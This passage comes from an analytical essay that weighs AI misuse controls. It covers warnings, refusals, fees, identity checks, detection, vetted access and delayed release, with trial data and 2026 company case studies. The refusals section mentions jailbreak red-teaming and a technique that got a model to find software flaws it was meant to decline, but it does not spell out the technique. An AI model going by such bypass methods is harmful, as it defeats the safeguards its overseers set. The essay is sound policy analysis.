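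2. The misuse reaches its victims. A social network can detect a fake image and stop it spreading, for example.
3. Others respond. Courts can punish the offender, and institutions can change their rules. In 2019 a student used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Partly in response, the federal government's comment website added tests that screen out automated submissions.

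Access controls belong to the first stage, where controls tend to be bluntest because the company must decide before it knows what the user will do with the answer. A question about how to break into a network could come from a thief or from the person who guards it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer later controls where those work well enough. They think limits on access are most justified when misuse could do great harm, when later controls would fail, or when a limit barely affects honest users. For instance, states restrict who can get nuclear weapons because defending against one is so difficult.

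### Weighing harm prevented against use lost

Anderljung and Hazell turn their Misuse-Use Tradeoff into a calculation with two ratios. The *value ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The *targetedness ratio* is the share of the harm that a control prevents, divided by the share of legitimate value that it destroys. (One sentence of the paper defines the second ratio upside down, but its equation uses this version.) Multiplying them gives the harm prevented for each unit of value lost:

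**harm prevented ÷ value lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio**

If the result is above 1, the control does more good than harm, leaving aside what it costs to run.

In the earlier example, casual users commit 10,000 acts that each do 1 unit of damage, and determined actors commit 1,000 acts that each do 50 units. This time the barrier also stops a few of the determined actors' acts.

| Control | Acts prevented | Damage prevented |
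|---|---|---|
| A barrier that stops 90% of casual and 10% of determined acts | 9,100 (83%) | 14,000 (23%) |
| A targeted measure that stops half of determined acts and no casual ones | 500 (5%) | 25,000 (42%) |
| Both | 9,550 (87%) | 36,500 (61%) |

If honest use of the same tool is worth 600,000 units, the value ratio is 0.1. The barrier is then worthwhile only if honest users lose less than 2.3% of that value, while the targeted measure is worthwhile even if they lose up to 4.2%.

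The targeted measure prevents more damage only because determined acts are so severe. If each did less than 22.5 units of damage, the barrier would prevent more. The barrier would also match the targeted measure if it stopped 32% of determined acts instead of 10%. Its effect on determined people is therefore worth knowing, even when it mostly stops casual ones.

### Warnings

Researchers have tested warnings in randomised trials, but have rarely tested other controls this way. In Australia, they built a working bodybuilding website, advertised it to young men on social media and placed fake adverts for pornography on it. When men clicked on an advert, the researchers showed a full-screen warning to some of them, chosen at random, and counted how many then tried to enter the pornography site.

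CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews research on crime prevention, rates such warnings "Effective" based on two trials. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022) describes one of these trials, which involved 528 men. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues later tested more messages, some of which offered help instead of threatening arrest.

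| What the advert offered | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography, first trial | 73% | 48% |
| The same, with later messages | About 75% | 35–47% |
| Free pornography for anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman | 60% | 43% (38% with an animation) |

The warnings stopped between about a quarter and a half of the men who would otherwise have gone on. The first two rows are probably not independent, because they seem to share a comparison group. The odds ratios that Prichard and colleagues report imply that 73% of their 100 unwarned men tried to enter, the same percentage as among the 100 unwarned men in the first trial.

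For legal and ethical reasons, these trials used legal pornography in place of illegal images. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) studied people who searched for illegal images. From February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub showed a warning to users in Britain whose search terms suggested that they wanted sexual images of children. In March 2022, it added a chatbot that referred them to a helpline. The site displayed about 4.4 million warnings in all.

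In one year of data, 2.18 million browsing sessions included a warning, and almost 82% of those had only one. In 5,637 sessions, about 0.3%, users kept searching despite the warnings. The share of all searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022.

The data may exaggerate the apparent contrast between a large casual majority and a tiny determined minority. Scanlan and colleagues had no figures from before the warnings began, so they couldn't tell how many people would have searched only once anyway. They also counted sessions, so someone who used a private browsing window could look like a new person on every visit. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, and nobody knows how many of the people who stopped went to another site.

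Interviews with offenders are less encouraging. Most of the arrested offenders interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* remembered no online warnings, and the rest had ignored them. But the sample would not have included anyone whom a warning had deterred for good. The interviews are therefore compatible with the trials, and both fit the idea that warnings work mainly on casual users.

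### Refusals

A refusal is stronger than a warning because the user can't click past it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, uses a milder form of refusal. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check for requests related to hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag a request, a weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

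That average combines users who were affected very differently. A biologist could hardly use Fable 5 for work, while someone planning a holiday was unaffected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first, because harmful and beneficial research can look alike. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

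In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped people with questions about health or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers still could not use the stronger one for that work.

Security specialists had similar complaints. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, according to SC Media.

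Most of the evidence that refusals work comes from tests by people paid to get around them. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice them before people use them widely. Refusals should therefore stop casual users much more often than determined actors. But no company seems to have published how many users give up after a refusal, so the 90% and 10% in the example are guesses.

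A refusal can hinder legitimate users more than it hinders attackers. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws that it should have declined to look for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

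The change prevented almost no harm from that technique alone, and it somewhat inconvenienced honest users. Anthropic defends it as part of a wide safety margin. If the system refuses many requests that are probably harmless, someone who gets slightly past its limits still hasn't reached anything dangerous. This is reasonable where the worst misuse is severe, but the margin's value depends on how often it stops someone who would have gone further, and nobody outside the company can check that.

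### Fees and usage limits

A fee deters people who don't want the harm enough to pay for it. The best evidence comes from the website attacks described earlier, where booters lost business when PayPal closed their accounts. The number of images on Grok also fell after X restricted the feature to subscribers.

Fees that rise with the amount of misuse can deter prolific offenders too. Anderljung and Hazell mention charging a small subscription fee for each social media account to make networks of fake accounts expensive. At $5 a month, a person with one account would pay $60 a year, while someone with 1,000 fake accounts would pay $60,000.

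AI companies' prices are too low to deter casual users. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens (word fragments), generating 200 messages of 100 words each would cost little more than a dollar. A higher price would deter students and people in poor countries long before it deterred a gang that steals millions. Price also has no effect on offenders who use stolen access keys, because someone else pays.

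A usage limit restricts how often each person can act. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who harass strangers, the ten with agents send 2,000 of the 2,990 messages. A limit of 20 messages per person would cut the total by 60%, to 1,190, and would affect only those ten. It would work equally well whether the ten were casual or determined, as long as they didn't open more accounts.

Usage limits are therefore a natural way to control agents, but honest businesses that write to thousands of customers would need an exemption. Limits also don't protect against harm that takes only a single act, as with a pathogen. Companies already use them on image generators and chatbots, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much misuse they prevent.

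### Identity checks

An identity check ties an account to a real person, usually through a passport or driving licence and sometimes a live selfie. It should put off people who misuse a tool because they feel anonymous. It also makes it harder for banned users to come back under a new name, as they could on Grok.

Checking users is less effective against someone with a clean record who plans to act once. Anderljung and Hazell suggest comparing users with lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, but this would miss such a person. The army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would have passed almost any check.

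There is little direct evidence on how well identity checks work for AI, but the Grok data suggest that identification alone isn't enough to prevent misuse. By late February 2026, only paying subscribers could make images on X, so most users had presumably given their payment details. Even so, 839 of the sampled accounts obtained sexualized pictures of real people. These users probably didn't expect anyone to use their payment details against them.

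Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy. A company that collects passports holds records worth stealing, and the stalkerware leaks show how badly some firms protect their customers' data. People without suitable documents may lose access altogether.

Without identity checks, a company may also have to block every user in order to block some. On 12 June 2026, after learning of Amazon's findings, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationalities immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

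### Searching for the few

Bans are the most targeted control if a company knows whom to ban, but offenders are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose a service has a billion users and an extraordinarily good detector that flags 99% of offenders and only 0.1% of innocent people. The table compares using it to search for 1,000 attackers and for a common kind of misuse.

| | Rare attackers | Common misuse |
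|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Offenders flagged | 990 | 9.9 million |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1 million | 990,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are offenders | 0.1% | 91% |

When a detector flags someone for a common kind of misuse, it is right about nine times in ten, but if the same detector is used to find rare attackers, only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is an attacker. Automatic bans could therefore be defensible for something like sexual deepfakes, but for terrorism they would punish about 1,010 innocent people for every attacker caught.

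Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If each person only gets an answer from a weaker model, which might cost them a dollar in inconvenience, the search is worthwhile when an attacker would do more than about $1,000 of damage. If each loses an account worth $500, that threshold rises to about $500,000. A mild response to many people can make sense where a ban would not, which is one argument for Fable 5's approach.

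People could also review the flagged accounts. At ten minutes each, a million reviews would keep about 90 people busy for a year, which the largest companies can afford. If a second check were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 980 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. In practice the mistakes would be related, because the innocent people flagged the first time are those who most resemble attackers, such as virologists and security researchers.

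Anderljung and Hazell recommend looking for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material. This should work well on Sherman's "power few", the small share of offenders who cause most of the harm. It could miss the people Bostrom worries about, who may need only a few requests and might spread them out.

A company has to store requests to see patterns across many of them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required that everything users send to its most capable models, including requests from business customers, be stored for 30 days. It promises to log every time an employee looks at this data, to delete nearly all of it after the 30 days, and not to train models on it. These limits address some privacy concerns, but a law firm or hospital still has to trust the company with material it may not have wanted anyone to keep.

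Detection is also easier to evade when people know how it works. Anderljung and Hazell therefore argue that companies should sometimes keep the details of a check, or even its existence, secret, as tax authorities do. Anthropic tried something like this with Fable 5 by secretly limiting the model's help with developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that after an outcry from AI researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Secrecy shifts more of the burden onto honest users, because they can't appeal against or work with a restriction they don't know about.

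### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a company asks the people who need a dangerous ability to prove that they can be trusted with it. This group is much smaller than the billion users the company would otherwise have to search for 1,000 attackers.

The best-known example began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June the partners could switch to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

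OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find flaws in a piece of code may come from its owner or from a thief, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the company should help. Knowing who is asking helps it decide. By April, OpenAI planned to expand its access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a more permissive model for those who went through further checks (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

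By October 2026, Anthropic had three levels of access for security work, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but often longer |
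| Specialized | Tests on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps with reviews |

Vetting should stop nearly all casual users, who won't write an application and wait for an answer. It should also stop many determined outsiders. It is weaker against dishonest insiders and people who steal an approved user's access. Anthropic partly addresses theft by requiring organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and it plans stricter rules from 15 December. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its current programme, acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

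The risk from insiders grows as a programme admits more users. If one approved user in 10,000 were dishonest, a programme with 1,000 users would probably have none, while one with 100,000 would have about ten. A company that admits many more honest researchers will therefore also admit a few more dangerous people, unless its checks improve.

Honest people who don't qualify for access lose a lot of capability. In August, OpenAI tested its permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on advanced security requests. It completed 95% of them, compared with 1.5% for the standard version, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. A defender without approval was therefore almost as restricted as an attacker. Under Anthropic's rules, independent researchers can't get the Red Team level. A small testing firm without a recognised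 accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers.

This exclusion may also make everyone less safe. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if academics lose access to the best models, society becomes less able to examine those models. Established companies can meet the requirements for access most easily, but a small charity or a town's water supplier may need the help more.

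The companies have responded to some of this. OpenAI says it wants to use objective, increasingly automatic criteria so that it doesn't arbitrarily decide who gets to defend themselves. In September it promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Anthropic's two-day target for the lowest access level is short enough that many individuals could get in. None of this helps a researcher whose work needs a higher level, and neither company has published how many honest applicants it turns away.

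### Delayed release

Delaying a release stops everyone for a while, including the most determined actors. It also deprives every honest user of the model, so it only makes sense if someone uses the time well. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic argued for withholding Mythos Preview because other developers would soon have models with similar abilities and the software industry needed time to prepare.

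Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came with the hacking safeguards, so the public still couldn't get the full abilities. Anthropic continued this arrangement in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model after tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

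A delay is most useful when the dangerous ability also helps defenders. If defenders with early access can fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, they will have fixed 19% after two months and 47% after six. The rate is invented, but it illustrates why a delay of a few months could matter a great deal and a delay of a few weeks may not. The calculation assumes that people install the fixes promptly, but many are slow to do so.

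Anthropic says Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws when Project Glasswing began. That shows defenders had plenty to work on, but not how many attacks the head start prevented. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review, judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear.

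A short delay helps less in biology, because nobody can fix the human body as quickly as a program. A few extra months would help only if governments used them to prepare, for example by improving outbreak detection or checks on DNA orders.

The US government has started to use delays as well. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic has since promised officials early access to its models and their safeguards so they can test whether the safeguards work. Early testing may reveal a weak safeguard before a determined actor finds it, but it doesn't stop any particular user.

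It is unclear whether the framework is really voluntary. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within days, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. Such a system could hold back a dangerous model that its maker wanted to sell, but it could also keep useful models from the public for political or mistaken reasons. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a worrying precedent because the finding that prompted it turned out to involve only things that weaker models could also do.

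### Open-weight models and displacement

All of these controls except delay require the company to run the model itself. Once it publishes the weights, it can't charge a fee, check anyone's identity or ban an offender, and users can remove the refusals.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so controls on a closed model keep a given ability away from determined people for months rather than years. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' test, the models that matched Fable 5 included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series whose earlier versions anyone can download.

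Critics can fairly argue that the controls burden honest researchers while serious attackers just switch models. The effect of switching depends on how many people switch and how well the substitute works. In the example, the targeted measure prevented 42% of the damage. If half of the determined actors it stopped moved to an open-weight model and did 60% as much damage with it, the measure would lose 30% of its benefit and still prevent 29% of the damage. If all of them moved to an equally good model, it would prevent none.

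Casual users should be less likely than determined ones to switch to another AI tool when one refuses them. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some knowledge, and few people would go to that trouble to mock a classmate. But undressing apps already provide open models to people who have never heard of such models, so a refusal by a mainstream chatbot may send some casual users to one of these apps. The refusal would then stop those users only if controls on suppliers also worked.

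Suppliers are easier to act against than either group of users because suppliers depend on hosting companies, app stores and payment firms. In the deepfake and booter markets, cutting suppliers off from these companies closed some services and disrupted others. It is much harder to justify cutting off a site that hosts thousands of general-purpose models, a few of which people misuse.

Developers of open-weight models can also delay release. Anderljung and Hazell propose that developers release image generators widely only when good tools exist to detect the images they produce. By the same reasoning, a developer would first offer a model through its own service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the harm looks tolerable. This would slow down researchers and small companies that rely on free models, and one developer that refused to wait could undo the benefit.

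Controlling access to closed models helps defenders mainly by giving them months before open-weight models catch up. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) uses this argument to support giving trusted defenders better models now, before attackers have them at scale. The argument is convincing for software, where defenders can fix a flaw permanently, but much less so for harassment or fraud, where no equivalent fix protects people from being humiliated or deceived.

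Other controls work regardless of which model an offender uses. A poison design does no harm until someone makes the poison, so Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies that make chemicals to order should screen those orders and cooperate with the police. Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored firms also targets production. Screening orders can stop a determined person who has the best open-weight model, and most people who use AI would never notice the check.
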